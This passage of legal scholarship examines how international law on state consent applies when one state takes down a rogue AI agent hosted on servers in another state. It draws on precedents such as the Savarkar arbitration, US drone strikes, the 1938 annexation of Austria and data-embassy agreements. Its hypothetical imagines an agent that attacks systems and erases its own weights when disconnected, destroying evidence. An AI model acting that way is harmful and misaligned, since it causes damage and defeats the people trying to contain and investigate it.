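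Iraq's interim government of 2004 had the opposite difficulty, since it held office in Baghdad but was unelected and at times lacked control of the territory. Lieblich notes in *Intervention and Consent* that the Security Council attached the government's letter of consent to a resolution that separately authorised the foreign troops. Again, the foreign states had a second legal basis in case the consent was insufficient.

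The United States had no such mandate when its forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026 and took him to the United States for trial. In *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?*, Kontorovich (2026) defends the operation on the ground that Washington recognised Edmundo González, Maduro's opponent in the 2024 election, as the legitimate head of government, which in his view made Maduro's objections irrelevant. González responded to the operation by telling Venezuelans that these were "decisive hours", which Kontorovich thinks could count as consent. He argues that each state must decide for itself whom to treat as another state's government, even though this leaves room for abuse. He gives the example of Russia's use of a purported request from Ukraine's ousted president, Viktor Yanukovych, in Crimea.

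Even if González could speak for Venezuela, his statement is weak evidence that he consented. It was a general message of hope made only in response to the operation, when approval could at most waive a claim. The United States also did not go on to treat González as the government. CIVICUS Lens' *Venezuela democracy no closer* reports that Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within hours and that Washington left the opposition out of its planning. President Trump recognised Rodríguez in March, according to EUAA's *Aftermath of US intervention*.

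A government without control of the country can still perform some legal acts. Opinio Juris' *Venezuela Beyond the Use of Force and Maduro’s Immunity* (2026) notes that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave full effect to the interim Venezuelan presidency's 2019 ratification of the American Convention on Human Rights. The United States recognised Juan Guaidó as interim president at the time. But accepting a human rights treaty gives people in the country more protection, whereas inviting foreign officials exposes them to another state's power. If authority depends on the rule at stake, inviting foreign officials should require a stronger claim to govern.

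For an on-site takedown, State A will usually need help from the government in control anyway, because only that government can send police to the data centre and keep the building secure. A remote operation needs no help from anyone in State B, so State A could disable the agent with only an exiled minister's emailed consent. Unless that minister's government fell within the exception for coups and ignored election results, the authorities in control could treat the operation as a violation of State B's sovereignty.

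## Tacit, secret and after-the-fact consent

State B's foreign ministry could settle most doubts about consent with one short written message, but governments often leave evidence that is much less clear. Officials help without saying that they consent, ministers agree in private and protest in public, or approval arrives after the operation is over.

State A cannot presume State B's consent, but State B can consent without saying so. The International Law Commission required consent to be "clearly established" but didn't prescribe a form for it. It accepted that a state can consent through the conduct of its officials, citing an arrest in Marseilles in 1910.

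### The Savarkar arbitration

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Arrest and Return of Savarkar* (1911) concerned Vinayak Damodar Savarkar, whom the British police were sending to India to face charges that included abetment of murder. On 29 June 1910 the head of London's police wrote to the head of the French Sûreté générale, the national police, that the steamer Morea would stop at Marseilles with Savarkar on board. France's interior ministry warned the local prefect that Indian revolutionaries in Europe might try to free him, and asked for precautions. A French police commissaire boarded the ship when it arrived on 7 July, offered to help the commander keep watch, and met the British officer in charge of the prisoner.

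Early the next morning Savarkar climbed out of a porthole, swam to the quay and ran. A brigadier of the French maritime gendarmerie chased him for about 500 metres and caught him. A crew member and two Indian policemen from the ship then helped the brigadier take him back on board. The whole incident lasted a few minutes. The brigadier, who knew no English, thought the fugitive was a sailor who had perhaps committed an offence on the ship. The Morea sailed on 9 July with Savarkar aboard, and France demanded his return.

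The two governments asked five arbitrators whether Britain had to give him back, and the tribunal decided that it did not. Britain had used neither fraud nor force, and everyone had acted in good faith. After the arrangements of the previous days, the British officers could well have expected French help. Nobody had disowned the brigadier's conduct before the ship left, so the British police "might naturally have believed" that he had followed instructions or that his superiors approved. The tribunal found no violation of French sovereignty. It admitted that the arrest and handover were irregular, but knew of no rule obliging a state to return a prisoner because a foreign official had handed him over by mistake.

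The Commission interpreted this as implied consent by France. But the word "consent" does not appear in the award, and the reasoning is closer to apparent authority, because it depends on what the British police could reasonably believe. The brigadier can hardly have intended to give up any French right, because he didn't know he was handling another state's prisoner.

The award would help State A most if the two governments had already been in contact. Suppose State B's cyber agency had written to State A about the agent days earlier and told its own staff to help contain it. If one of the agency's engineers then disconnected the server while State A's specialists supplied the address, State A could reasonably treat the engineer's help as State B's. State A's case would be weaker if the engineer handed over a password and State A's team did the work, because in Marseilles the French official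 made the arrest and the foreigners only assisted.

If the governments had no earlier contact, a local police officer letting State A's team into the data centre proves little beyond that officer's willingness to help. The Savarkar award does not help State A if the engineer works for the company rather than for State B.

Whether silence implies consent also depends on whether the state had time to object. France had about a day to do so while the ship was still in port, but a takedown may leave no time at all. If State A's team deletes the agent's weights ninety seconds after the engineer lets the team in, nobody senior in State B has had a chance to disown the engineer, so State A can't infer anything from State B's silence.

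### Silence, toleration and inability to object

Silence sometimes has the same effect as active help. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), a border dispute between Cambodia and Thailand. French experts had drawn a map at the request of Siam, as Thailand was then called. The map was not binding at first, but the Court held that Siam had later accepted it by its conduct, including its failure to object.

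Siam had years to study the map, whereas State B may not know that State A has entered a server. A similar problem arises in customary law, where silence counts as acceptance of a new rule only if the silent state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why silence isn't always golden* points out that a state that has not discovered an espionage operation fails the first condition, so its silence is not evidence of acceptance. The same must be true of a remote takedown that State B never noticed.

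State B may also know about an operation and tolerate it. Perhaps its cyber agency noticed State A on its networks twice last year and kept quiet to avoid a quarrel or to learn State A's methods. That may weaken any complaint about those two operations, but it doesn't authorise a third. To claim tacit consent, State A should be able to point to something State B did to make the new operation possible, such as opening a connection or keeping its own police away at State A's request.

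The hardest case is an unanswered warning. State A emails State B at midnight that it will isolate a server at 2 a.m. unless B objects, and nobody replies. If silence alone counted as consent, any acting state could obtain it by writing when the host's offices are closed. Two states can agree beforehand that silence will mean yes, and some treaties provide for this "deemed consent", but one state cannot impose that meaning on another.

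A proposal by Arnulf Lorca, discussed in *Consent and the use of force* (Byrne, 2016), goes further and infers consent from weakness. It concerns governments that may want to act against an armed group on their territory but are too weak to do so. Lorca thinks such a government can neither agree nor object meaningfully to foreign force, and would imply its consent. In return, the intervening state would have to accept strict conditions, including a role for the host in choosing targets and a guarantee fund for civilian deaths. Byrne objects that this bases consent on what a state can do instead of what it wants. The objection seems right, because State B can refuse to let State A isolate a server even if it has no engineers who could do it themselves. Lorca's proposal is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's ban on presuming consent.

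### Secret consent and the US drone strikes

Byrne mainly examines whether host states' consent could justify American drone strikes on armed groups in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Missile strikes raise questions about killing that takedowns usually don't, but the strikes provide unusually detailed evidence of how governments consent to actions they may not want to defend in public.

Pakistan's prime minister, Yousuf Raza Gilani, publicly opposed US drone strikes in 2008 but privately endorsed them, or at least indicated that the government would stay silent. The army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, covertly asked for more drones. Leaked documents indicate close cooperation between Pakistan's government and the CIA from 2007 to 2011. In 2011 Pakistan expelled the United States from an airbase used for drone flights, and parliament condemned the strikes. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif called them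 a violation of sovereignty in 2013. Byrne concludes that Pakistan's secret consent was valid until Sharif withdrew it, and that the United States needed another justification, such as self-defence, for the 38 or more strikes that followed. The evidence of consent is thinner for the two years before the withdrawal, because the leaked documents stop in 2011 and Pakistan's public acts that year suggest that it no longer consented.

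Yemen was more open. President Hadi publicly acknowledged approving American strikes, and reportedly approved each one. But Human Rights Watch reported that Hadi regarded a general consent, first given by his predecessor, Saleh, as still binding. Yemen's government told the UN special rapporteur Ben Emmerson that Washington routinely asked permission before each strike and did not go ahead if Yemen refused. Emmerson noticed that the two accounts conflicted and asked for clarification. Byrne accepts that Yemen consented, but adds that if it approved each strike separately, one needs to know which official gave each approval.

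For Somalia, Byrne relies almost entirely on public statements. In 2007 the president said the United States had a right to bomb suspects in the attacks on its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. In 2011 the defence minister welcomed strikes against the armed group al-Shabab. A later president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, supported strikes on foreign fighters in 2013, and in 2014 the government said it had known about a strike in advance. Byrne admits that these statements are "far from definitive" but concludes that Somalia validly consented, except that Mohamud's support did not extend to strikes on Somalis.

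That conclusion is generous. The 2007 statement concerns what the United States was entitled to do in its own defence, which is different from giving it permission. Knowing about an operation in advance isn't consent either, even if the government was pleased with the result. If State B's spokesperson said after a takedown that State A "had informed us", State A would still have to show that somebody had consented. Byrne also considers the American case weak in both Yemen and Somalia, mainly because neither government controlled much of its territory, and advises against relying on consent alone.

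Scholars disagree about whether secret consent can be valid. Mary Ellen O'Connell requires "express, public consent". Sikander Shah considers secret consent legally questionable, citing the League of Nations' rule against secret treaties. Sean Murphy sees no need for publicity, because a state could later produce evidence of consent before whatever body had to decide the dispute. Byrne agrees with Murphy. The League's rule applied to treaties, no present rule requires a state to publish its consent, and Roberto Ago told the Commission in 1979 that consent could be tacit or implicit. Byrne thinks consent has to be clear to the two governments involved but need not be public.

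This is probably the law, but it makes State A's permission hard to use. Its best proof may be a classified note it promised never to release. If reporters discover the takedown, State B can deny everything, as Gilani's public protests show. The United States could fall back on self-defence. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, relied on that argument alone when he defended the drone programme in 2010, even though Pakistan was cooperating that year, according to the leaked documents. State A could rarely claim self-defence. Murphy's answer also depends on a court or tribunal eventually hearing the case. Most disputes over a takedown would never reach one, and State A would have to defend itself in public without its main evidence.

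Secrecy also removes a domestic check on the host government. Pakistan's parliament could condemn the strikes, but it could not question ministers about an agreement they denied making. Some governments invite foreign cyber teams without announcing it, and there are sometimes good reasons to keep a takedown secret, such as preventing the operator from moving the agent elsewhere. Those reasons usually no longer apply once the server is offline. State B could therefore consent in a confidential written message that names the official responsible, and agree with State A on a date after which either government may publish it.

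### Approval after the event

Under Article 45 of the ILC Articles, a state can lose its right to complain about a wrongful act by waiving the claim or by acquiescing, which means behaving as though it has let the claim drop. Neither makes the act lawful retroactively.

A waiver can be implicit but must be unequivocal. When Nauru sued Australia over land damaged by phosphate mining, Australia argued that Nauru's leaders had given up the claim in an agreement about the industry and in statements made around independence. The International Court of Justice found no waiver because the agreement didn't mention one and the statements were unclear. A state can also waive part of a claim without meaning to. Russia's embassy repeatedly asked Turkey for the outstanding capital of a debt without mentioning interest, and after Turkey paid, a tribunal held that Russia had abandoned its claim to the interest.

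Losing a claim through delay is harder. International law sets no general time limit, and in the Tagliaferro case the umpire allowed a claim 31 years after the damage because the claimant state had given immediate notice of the claim. The Commission considered the decisive factor to be whether the delay had harmed the other state, in the sense that the state could reasonably have expected the claim to be dropped.

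Suppose State A's specialists isolate the server remotely at 2 a.m., after failing to reach anyone in State B. At 8 a.m. State B's foreign ministry reads State A's account of the operation and replies, "We approve the measures taken and will make no claim over them." That is a clear waiver from an office with authority to give it. State A will owe State B nothing, but it still acted unlawfully for six hours. During that time State B could have taken countermeasures to make State A stop, which it could not have done if it had consented at 1:59. The waiver also does not permit State A to repeat the operation next week.

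If State A's specialists still control the server at 8 a.m., they need permission for what they do next. State B could make the rest of the operation lawful by consenting to it then. But the phrase "the measures taken" refers only to past actions, so State A should ask State B to add a sentence allowing it to keep the server isolated until a stated hour.

A vaguer reply, such as "We are glad that the agent has been stopped", would protect State A much less, because it welcomes the result without giving up any claim over how State A achieved it. If State A had copied the disk at 4 a.m. and left this out of its account, the waiver would not cover the copying. State B might even be able to set the whole waiver aside, because a material error caused by the other state's misrepresentation can invalidate it. State B also cannot waive a claim that belongs to State D, whose ministry may have lost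 its service at 2 a.m.

State A might argue that the emergency excused it from waiting. In the Rainbow Warrior arbitration, France pleaded distress after removing two officers from the Pacific island of Hao, where an agreement with New Zealand required them to stay. The tribunal required France to show extreme urgency, either promptly acknowledged by New Zealand afterwards or otherwise clearly demonstrated. France also had to show that it had restored the original situation once the emergency ended and had tried in good faith to obtain New Zealand's consent. By a majority, the tribunal accepted the plea for one officer, who had a real medical problem, and rejected it for the other.

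State A could seldom plead distress, because the ILC Articles limit that plea to an official saving their own life or the lives of people in their care. It should still try to reach State B and record every attempt. Without that record, State A would struggle to explain why it hadn't waited for a reply that came six hours later, though the record would not make the isolation lawful.

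## Consent given under pressure or without the facts

State A cannot rely on clear consent from the right office if it obtained that consent by a threat, a bribe or a lie. The International Law Commission pointed to the rules on the validity of treaties as "relevant guidance" on the defects that invalidate consent (error, fraud, corruption and coercion), but did not define those defects itself.

### From treaties to telephone calls

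Articles 48 to 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cover consent affected by error, fraud, corruption or coercion. Under Article 48, a state can disown its consent to a treaty if it was mistaken about a fact that was an essential basis of that consent, unless it contributed to the error or had reason to suspect one. Article 49 covers fraud by another negotiating state. Article 50 covers corruption of a state's representative by another negotiating state, directly or through someone else. State A can openly offer to cover State B's costs as part of a bargain, but offering State B's duty officer a well-paid job in return for consent is corruption.

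The Convention has two articles on coercion. Article 51 concerns threats against the representative personally, such as a threat to publish a minister's private messages. Article 52 concerns the threat or use of force against the state itself, in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

An agreement made by telephone in a crisis falls outside the Convention, which applies only to written agreements. But Article 3 preserves the legal force of unwritten agreements and any customary rules that govern them. Lieblich cites Anthony Aust, a writer on treaty law, who considered a 1992 telephone agreement between Denmark and Finland binding. Lieblich also argues that at least two customary rules apply to informal agreements on intervention: states must keep them, and coercion nullifies them. Those two rules do not cover error, fraud or corruption, but the Commission expressly applied all three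 to consent.

The Convention's procedure is much harder to apply to takedown permissions. Under Article 65, a state that alleges a defect must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. It would make little sense to require State B to wait three months before disowning a permission that lasts 48 hours.

### Austria in 1938

The Commission's example of coerced consent is Germany's annexation of Austria. On 12 February 1938 Hitler threatened the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, with immediate invasion, and Schuschnigg agreed to put the Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart in charge of the police. On 11 March Hermann Göring made further demands, each backed by the same threat. Schuschnigg resigned, and President Miklas, after refusing, appointed Seyss-Inquart chancellor.

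By then Hitler had ordered German troops to cross the border at dawn. Göring telephoned the German embassy in Vienna and dictated a telegram in which Austria's new government would urgently request those troops to prevent bloodshed. He added that Seyss-Inquart did not have to send it, as long as he said "Agreed". The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg found in its 1946 judgment that Seyss-Inquart neither sent the telegram nor said "Agreed", and had apparently asked an embassy official named Keppler to pass on his protests against the occupation. Keppler nevertheless told Berlin that evening that Seyss-Inquart agreed, and the German press quoted the unsent telegram as a genuine request.

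The defence argued at Nuremberg that many Austrians had wanted the union and that Germany had achieved it without bloodshed. The tribunal considered this immaterial because "the methods employed to achieve the object were those of an aggressor". It did not discuss consent as a separate legal question. The Commission later summarised the judgment as holding that Austria had not consented and that any consent would have been coerced. The facts support that summary, although it is more explicit about consent than the judgment was.

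Even a genuine signature would not have made the consent valid if Germany had obtained it through threats. In March 1939 the Czech president, Emil Hácha, signed an agreement in Berlin at 4.30 in the morning giving up his country's independence, after the Germans told him that their troops already had orders to march and Göring threatened to destroy Prague from the air. A successful bluff would also invalidate consent, because Article 52 covers threats as well as the use of force. The Nuremberg prosecutors cited General Jodl's diary as evidence of a scheme to fake military pressure on Miklas in February 1938, according to the trial transcript published by Harvard Law School.

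State A can legitimately send State B a draft permission to save time. But if State A's team already has orders to go in whatever State B answers, the draft starts to resemble the telegram Göring dictated in 1938 for Austria to request German troops.

### Threats and hard bargaining

The rule against treaties imposed by force is fairly recent. *The Nullity of Treaties Imposed by Unlawful Coercion, in Historical Perspective* (Yáñez-Barnuevo, 2022) traces how it replaced the doctrines that prevailed before the First World War, through the Kellogg-Briand Treaty of 1928 and especially the UN Charter. Today, if State A threatened to send soldiers into the data centre unless State B agreed to a takedown, State B's agreement would be void.

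State A might instead threaten to stop selling AI chips to State B. Lawyers disagree about whether economic pressure can ever count as "force" under Article 52. Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025) sets out the arguments in an analysis of American pressure on Ukraine over a minerals deal. Most commentators read "force" as armed force, its meaning in Article 2(4) of the Charter. The drafting history supports this reading. At the Vienna conference, some states proposed adding economic and political pressure to the article, but withdrew the amendment after a minority firmly opposed it.

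They instead got a declaration annexed to the conference's final act, which the United Nations (1969) circulated to its members. In it, the conference "solemnly condemns" military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty in violation of sovereign equality and freedom of consent. States adopted the declaration by 102 votes to none, with four abstentions.

Supporters of a broader reading, including Olivier Corten, argue that the declaration is part of the context for interpreting Article 52. They also note that Article 52 refers to the "principles" of the Charter, not only to Article 2(4). Hersch Lauterpacht, who drafted an early version of the rule for the Commission, thought that starving a country by cutting off its imports could amount to physical compulsion. On this reading, economic pressure voids a treaty only in exceptional cases, when its effects are comparable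 to those of armed force.

A Just Security analysis suggests that the pressure on Ukraine could meet even that standard. In early 2025 the United States demanded a large share of Ukraine's mineral revenues, then suspended military aid and intelligence sharing while Russia was still attacking. The analysis adds that the deal might be void even if "force" means only armed force, because Washington was exploiting Russia's use of armed force and Article 52 does not specify who must use it. Kirsten Schmalenbach, one of the commentators the analysis cites, rejects extending the article to force used by another state.

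The narrow reading of Article 52 is the better one, because states could have included economic pressure and chose a non-binding text instead. Economic pressure may still be unlawful in itself. In the preamble to its 1970 declaration on friendly relations, the United Nations General Assembly recalled states' duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed at another state's political independence. The Commission also did not limit "coercion" to force when it wrote about consent under Article 20. A tribunal could therefore find that State B had not freely consented if, for example, State A had threatened to cut off most of State B's electricity in midwinter. But a threat to withhold chips, which State A is normally free to sell or not, looks like hard bargaining.

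State A's most likely threat is "We will do this with or without you." If soldiers would carry out the takedown, Article 52 applies. If State A means that its engineers will disconnect the server remotely, it is threatening to violate State B's sovereignty but probably not to use force, so Article 52 does not clearly apply. State B's consent is still doubtful, because its only alternative was to have the takedown carried out without its consent. A resigned reply from State B's official, such as "We can't stop you," does not give permission.

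The case would be different if State A threatened to do something it had a right to do, such as ordering its own companies to stop serving the data centre. The danger from the agent also puts pressure on State B, but State A does not coerce State B by describing that danger accurately.

Some bargains combine an offer with a threat. In December 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo invited Rwandan troops to fight a Hutu militia on its territory. In return, Rwanda promised to stop supporting Laurent Nkunda, a rebel fighting the Congolese government. Lieblich classifies the operation as consensual, but only by assuming that Rwanda's earlier support for the rebels did not amount to coercion. The same issue would arise if State A had been hacking State B's networks for months and offered to stop in exchange for access to the data centre. State B would be granting access to get something State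 A already owed it.

### The American strikes in Nigeria

Recent US strikes in Nigeria illustrate how hard it is to prove coercion. In November 2025 President Trump suggested that American forces might go into Nigeria "guns-a-blazing" to attack Islamist militants who were killing Christians, and told the Pentagon to prepare, according to Just Security's *The Political Theater Behind Trump’s “Guns-a-Blazing” Nigeria Threat*. On Christmas Day the United States bombed targets in northern Nigeria. Chatham House's *How Nigeria flipped the script on Trump* (2026) reports that Trump said the strikes carried out his earlier threat, but that Nigeria's government kept good relations with Washington.

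In SaharaReporters (2025), a Nigerian minister said the strikes were part of international cooperation based on mutual respect, while Auwal Rafsanjani, who leads a civil society organisation, denied that Washington had obtained any approval. The African Mirror asked whether Nigeria had agreed out of fear that the United States would otherwise act alone. It quoted a security analyst who had told Reuters that a Nigerian delegation visited the United States after the threat and "agreements were signed".

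The threat is well documented and was a threat of force, so Nigeria's consent was void if the threat produced it. But Nigeria had its own reasons to want help against armed groups in the north, so the sequence of events does not prove that the threat led it to consent. The Centre for Community Law raised a separate doubt, inferring from remarks by Daniel Bwala, an adviser to Nigeria's president, that the government may have believed the United States could pursue Islamic State in any country without that country's consent. A government that believes this may cooperate without deciding to consent, because it thinks it has no right to refuse.

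### What the host state needs to know

Neither Article 20 nor its commentary contains a list of facts that the acting state must disclose. The rules on error and fraud are a reasonable guide: State A should correct any false assumption that State B is likely to make and that would affect its answer. For a takedown, this covers at least five matters:

- **The target.** State A should identify the machine, explain why it believes the agent is there, and mention any other users it knows of, including State D's ministry.
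- **The method.** State B needs to know what State A's specialists will do to the machine and whether anyone can undo it.
- **Likely outages.** An estimate should include the worst plausible case as well as the expected one.
- **Data.** State A should say which files and logs its specialists will be able to see, and whether they will keep copies.
- **Uncertainty.** If State A has never tried the method on this agent, or is only fairly confident that it has found the right server, State B should hear that too.

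Uncertainty is the easiest of these to leave out, because an official seeking urgent approval wants to sound sure. But early accounts of an AI incident are often wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, they got the number of attackers wrong.

State A may have good reasons to keep some facts secret, such as an informant's identity or the software flaw it plans to use. It can tell State B that it is withholding them, but it cannot give a false answer instead. Once told, State B can refuse or accept the risk, and it would struggle to complain later about an omission it knew of.

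### Falsehoods, mistakes and unasked questions

Suppose State A asks State B for permission to "isolate" the server, and State B agrees. State A has examined another copy of the agent and found that it erases its stored weights when it loses its network connection, so State A expects the isolation to destroy the model. State B wants the weights as evidence.

State B has to argue that its consent was defective, because State A stayed within the limits of that consent. State A's specialists only cut the connections, as State B had allowed, and the agent then deleted the weights. If the specialists had deleted the weights themselves, they would have exceeded a permission to isolate.

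If State B asked whether the weights would survive and State A said yes, knowing they probably would not, that would be fraud. State B would have to show that the lie induced it to consent, which would be easy if it had explained why it wanted the weights.

If State B never asked, State A's silence is harder to classify. The Convention does not define fraudulent conduct, and silence alone may not amount to fraud. But State A used the word "isolate", which suggests something reversible, while expecting a permanent loss. If it also knew that State B wanted the evidence, a tribunal could well treat the request as deceitful. State A could have avoided the problem by telling State B that it expected the model to erase itself when State A disconnected it.

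Suppose instead that State A had tested the method on a copy that did not erase itself, and told State B in good faith that the weights would survive. This is not fraud, but State B can plead error if the survival of the weights was an essential basis of its consent. It could not do so if its own cyber agency had read a public report describing the self-erasure. The International Court of Justice similarly rejected Thailand's plea of error about the map in the Temple of Preah Vihear case, partly because Siamese officials could have seen the problem.

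It is also possible that neither government thought about the weights. Article 48 applies only if the state assumed that a fact existed, and State B can hardly claim to have assumed something it never considered, so its consent would probably stand. State B should therefore ask, before it agrees, what the operation could destroy that could not be restored.

### What a defect means for a finished takedown

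Some defects make consent void from the start, while others only entitle State B to disown it. Applied by analogy, the Convention's rules would give these results:

| Defect | Status of State B's permission | State A's position on what it has already done |
|---|---|---|
| Error, with State A in good faith | Valid until State B disowns it | The later loss of consent does not by itself make the takedown unlawful |
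| Fraud or corruption by State A | Valid until State B disowns it, wholly or in part | State A cannot rely on good faith |
| Threats by State A against State B's official | No legal effect | State A cannot rely on good faith |
| Threat or use of force by State A against State B | Void | State A cannot rely on good faith |

An honest mistake matters most while the operation is still going on. If State B discovers the error halfway through, it can disown its consent and State A must stop. If the takedown is over, State B can ask State A to restore the earlier position as far as possible, for instance by handing over any logs it copied. State B cannot treat State A's past conduct as wrongful merely because of the error.

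If State A obtained consent by fraud, State B can treat the whole operation as unauthorised, including the isolation it thought it had approved. Under Article 44 it may instead reject only the affected part, if that part is separable. If State A had lied about copying files, for example, State B could reject the copying and still want the server kept offline. It could not divide the permission this way if cutting the connection destroyed the model. The weights could not be recovered, so State B would probably have to seek compensation.

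Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts and then accepts the treaty as valid, expressly or by its conduct, can no longer invoke error, fraud or corruption to invalidate it. If State B discovers the lie at noon and asks State A to keep the server isolated until evening, it should therefore add that it does not accept the original permission as valid.

Article 45 does not apply to coercion. This exception makes sense because a government that was too frightened to refuse may still be too frightened to protest later. Just Security, citing Schmalenbach, notes that a victim's compliance under continuing duress does not cure a coerced treaty. Similarly, Lieblich notes that approval given after foreign forces have arrived may be a sign of coercion. Iraq first consented to the coalition's presence while under occupation, although the UN Security Council did not treat that consent as invalid.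 State A would raise the same suspicion if it asked State B to approve a takedown when State A's specialists already controlled the server.

If consent is void, the acting state is in the same legal position as if it had never had permission. Lieblich (2019), in *The International Wrongfulness of Unlawful Consensual Interventions*, explains that a military operation then counts as an intervention against the host state's will and violates the rules on the use of force. A remote isolation would more often breach only the host state's sovereignty, but State A would be fully responsible for that breach.

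## Other states that share the infrastructure

When an operation needs the consent of several states, one state's consent does not excuse a wrong to another. The International Law Commission's commentary to Article 20 illustrates this with the customs union that Germany and Austria planned in 1931. Both governments wanted the union, but their peace treaties after the First World War bound them to other countries. Germany had promised all the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles that it would respect Austria's independence, and Austria had accepted a duty to maintain that independence in the Treaty of Saint-Germain. Neither could release the other from obligations owed to other states. The Permanent Court of International Justice advised, by eight votes to seven, that the union would be incompatible with Austria's commitments. Both peace treaties allowed the Council of the League of Nations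 to approve a change in Austria's independence. A treaty on AI emergencies might similarly let one body consent for all the host states.

In 1931 the other states could invoke treaty rights. A takedown may affect people in dozens of countries, but some of their governments will have no right that the takedown could breach.

### Which third states have rights

State A also needs permission from any other state that hosts a copy of the agent, because that state is in the same position as State B. State A could accidentally act without this permission. For example, its specialists might use their access to State B's server to send a shutdown command that every copy obeys, which would also stop the copies in other countries.

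State D's position is harder to assess because the hardware its ministry uses is outside State D. The rule of sovereignty mainly protects territory. The African Union's common position, which Kurosaki quotes, concerns infrastructure "located on the territory of a foreign State", so it would support a complaint by State B but not one by State D. State D could argue that a ministry's work is an inherently governmental function wherever its servers are, and that interrupting it therefore violates State D's sovereignty. State D's claim would be stronger if a treaty with State B protected its data.

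For other states, the only effect may be that their users lose a service. Those losses can be very large. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* reports that airports froze and a stock market shut after drones hit Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026. But a state has no general right to have foreign data centres keep serving its citizens. The Commission took a similar approach to countermeasures, which do not become unlawful because of "indirect or consequential effects" on third parties, as long as those effects breach no separate obligation.

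If State A disconnects a server in State B that controls pumps in a neighbouring country, and the pumps fail, the neighbour has lost the use of equipment on its own territory. Most Western states hold that causing such a loss could violate the neighbour's sovereignty. State A should therefore ask the data centre company what the server controls as well as who rents it.

### The Estonian data embassy in Luxembourg

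State D would have the clearest right if its servers were in a data embassy, a facility where one state keeps government data on another's territory under an agreed immunity. Estonia signed the first data embassy agreement, with Luxembourg, on 20 June 2017.

Estonia chose not to rely on the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies. Laura Kask explained in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out whether the Convention covered its servers. Lawyers at Baker Botts, writing in Bloomberg Law, also consider relying on the diplomatic treaties alone risky, because the treaties apply only to traditional missions.

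Estonia and Luxembourg have described the centre's status differently. Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg, in the explanatory statement printed with the agreement in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), denies that the centre is legally or diplomatically an embassy. The agreement's text supports Luxembourg's view, because it transfers no territory and Luxembourg's own law still applies where international and EU law leave gaps.

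Even so, Luxembourg gave up a good deal of control:

- Its officials may not enter the premises without approval from Estonia's authorised representative.
- Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and nobody may search or requisition its data.
- Communications to and from the premises may not be subject to "any restriction of any kind".
- Luxembourg must protect the premises against intrusion as well as it protects its own.

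Suppose State B had signed the same agreement with State D, and the agent had broken into State D's racks. State B could not send its police in, and its courts could not order a seizure. It could not even isolate the racks from outside the room, because that would restrict their communications. It could not let State A's specialists in either, because it would have promised to keep intruders out. State D would also have to agree to action against those racks. State B could not regain its authority in time by ending the agreement, because termination takes effect only after 24 months.

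The agreement lets Luxembourg presume Estonia's approval to enter in case of fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures and "could constitute a danger for safety". This does not conflict with the Commission's rule against presuming consent, because Estonia agreed to the presumption beforehand. An agent's attack on a hospital's systems might well qualify as such an emergency, and Luxembourg's technicians could then go in and cut the power. But the presumption covers entry only by Luxembourg's own officials, not by a foreign team, and it does not lift the ban on searching the data.

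If State B ignored the agreement and let State A in, State A's operation would be lawful towards State B, but State B would have broken its promise to State D. Whether State A would also have wronged State D is less certain, because State A is not a party to the agreement and a treaty does not normally bind outsiders. Mando Rachovitsa examines what other states owe a data embassy under diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty, according to the paper's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Luxembourg's statement that the 1961 Convention does not apply is an obstacle to the argument from diplomatic law. If State A knew about the agreement, it could still hardly claim to have believed that State B's consent was enough.

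A true data embassy has its own dedicated space, so another customer's agent would not normally run there. In the invented case, State D's ministry shares a machine with the agent, so it probably rents ordinary cloud capacity. Daniel Nieto, a Gartner analyst quoted in *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026), points out that such arrangements leave the data entirely subject to the host's courts, laws and warrants. State D might invoke the general immunity of foreign state property in government use. But the machine belongs to the company, and this immunity mainly restrains courts, so it probably would not prevent State B from allowing a temporary disconnection.

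### Saudi Arabia's draft law on AI hubs

Some governments now want to host other countries' data as a business. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes protection by treaty, as in Luxembourg, from protection under a host's own statute, as in Bahrain, where foreign law can apply to designated cloud services. Saudi Arabia's proposal combines the two.

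The Saudi communications regulator, CST (2025), published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and invited comments until 14 May. The law is not yet in force. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not enacted, and Internet Policy Review still called it a draft in August 2026.

CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) compares the three kinds of data centre that the Saudi draft creates. A foreign government would run a "private hub" for its own use, under its own law and a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. An outside operator would run an "extended hub", hosting services under the foreign government's law. A Saudi company would run a "virtual hub" for customers from many countries, and the law of each customer's home state would govern that customer's data.

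Private hubs would most limit Saudi Arabia's power to consent. According to Pinsent Masons, the immunities would extend to staff, whereas the Luxembourg agreement protects no individuals. Saudi officials could still enter in an emergency, but summaries of the draft differ on what counts as one. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, gives fire and national emergencies as examples. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* adds floods and cybersecurity threats. For a takedown, the most important detail in the draft is whether cybersecurity threats count. If they do, Saudi Arabia could enter a private hub to deal with a rogue agent without the foreign government's approval; otherwise, it might have to wait for that approval.

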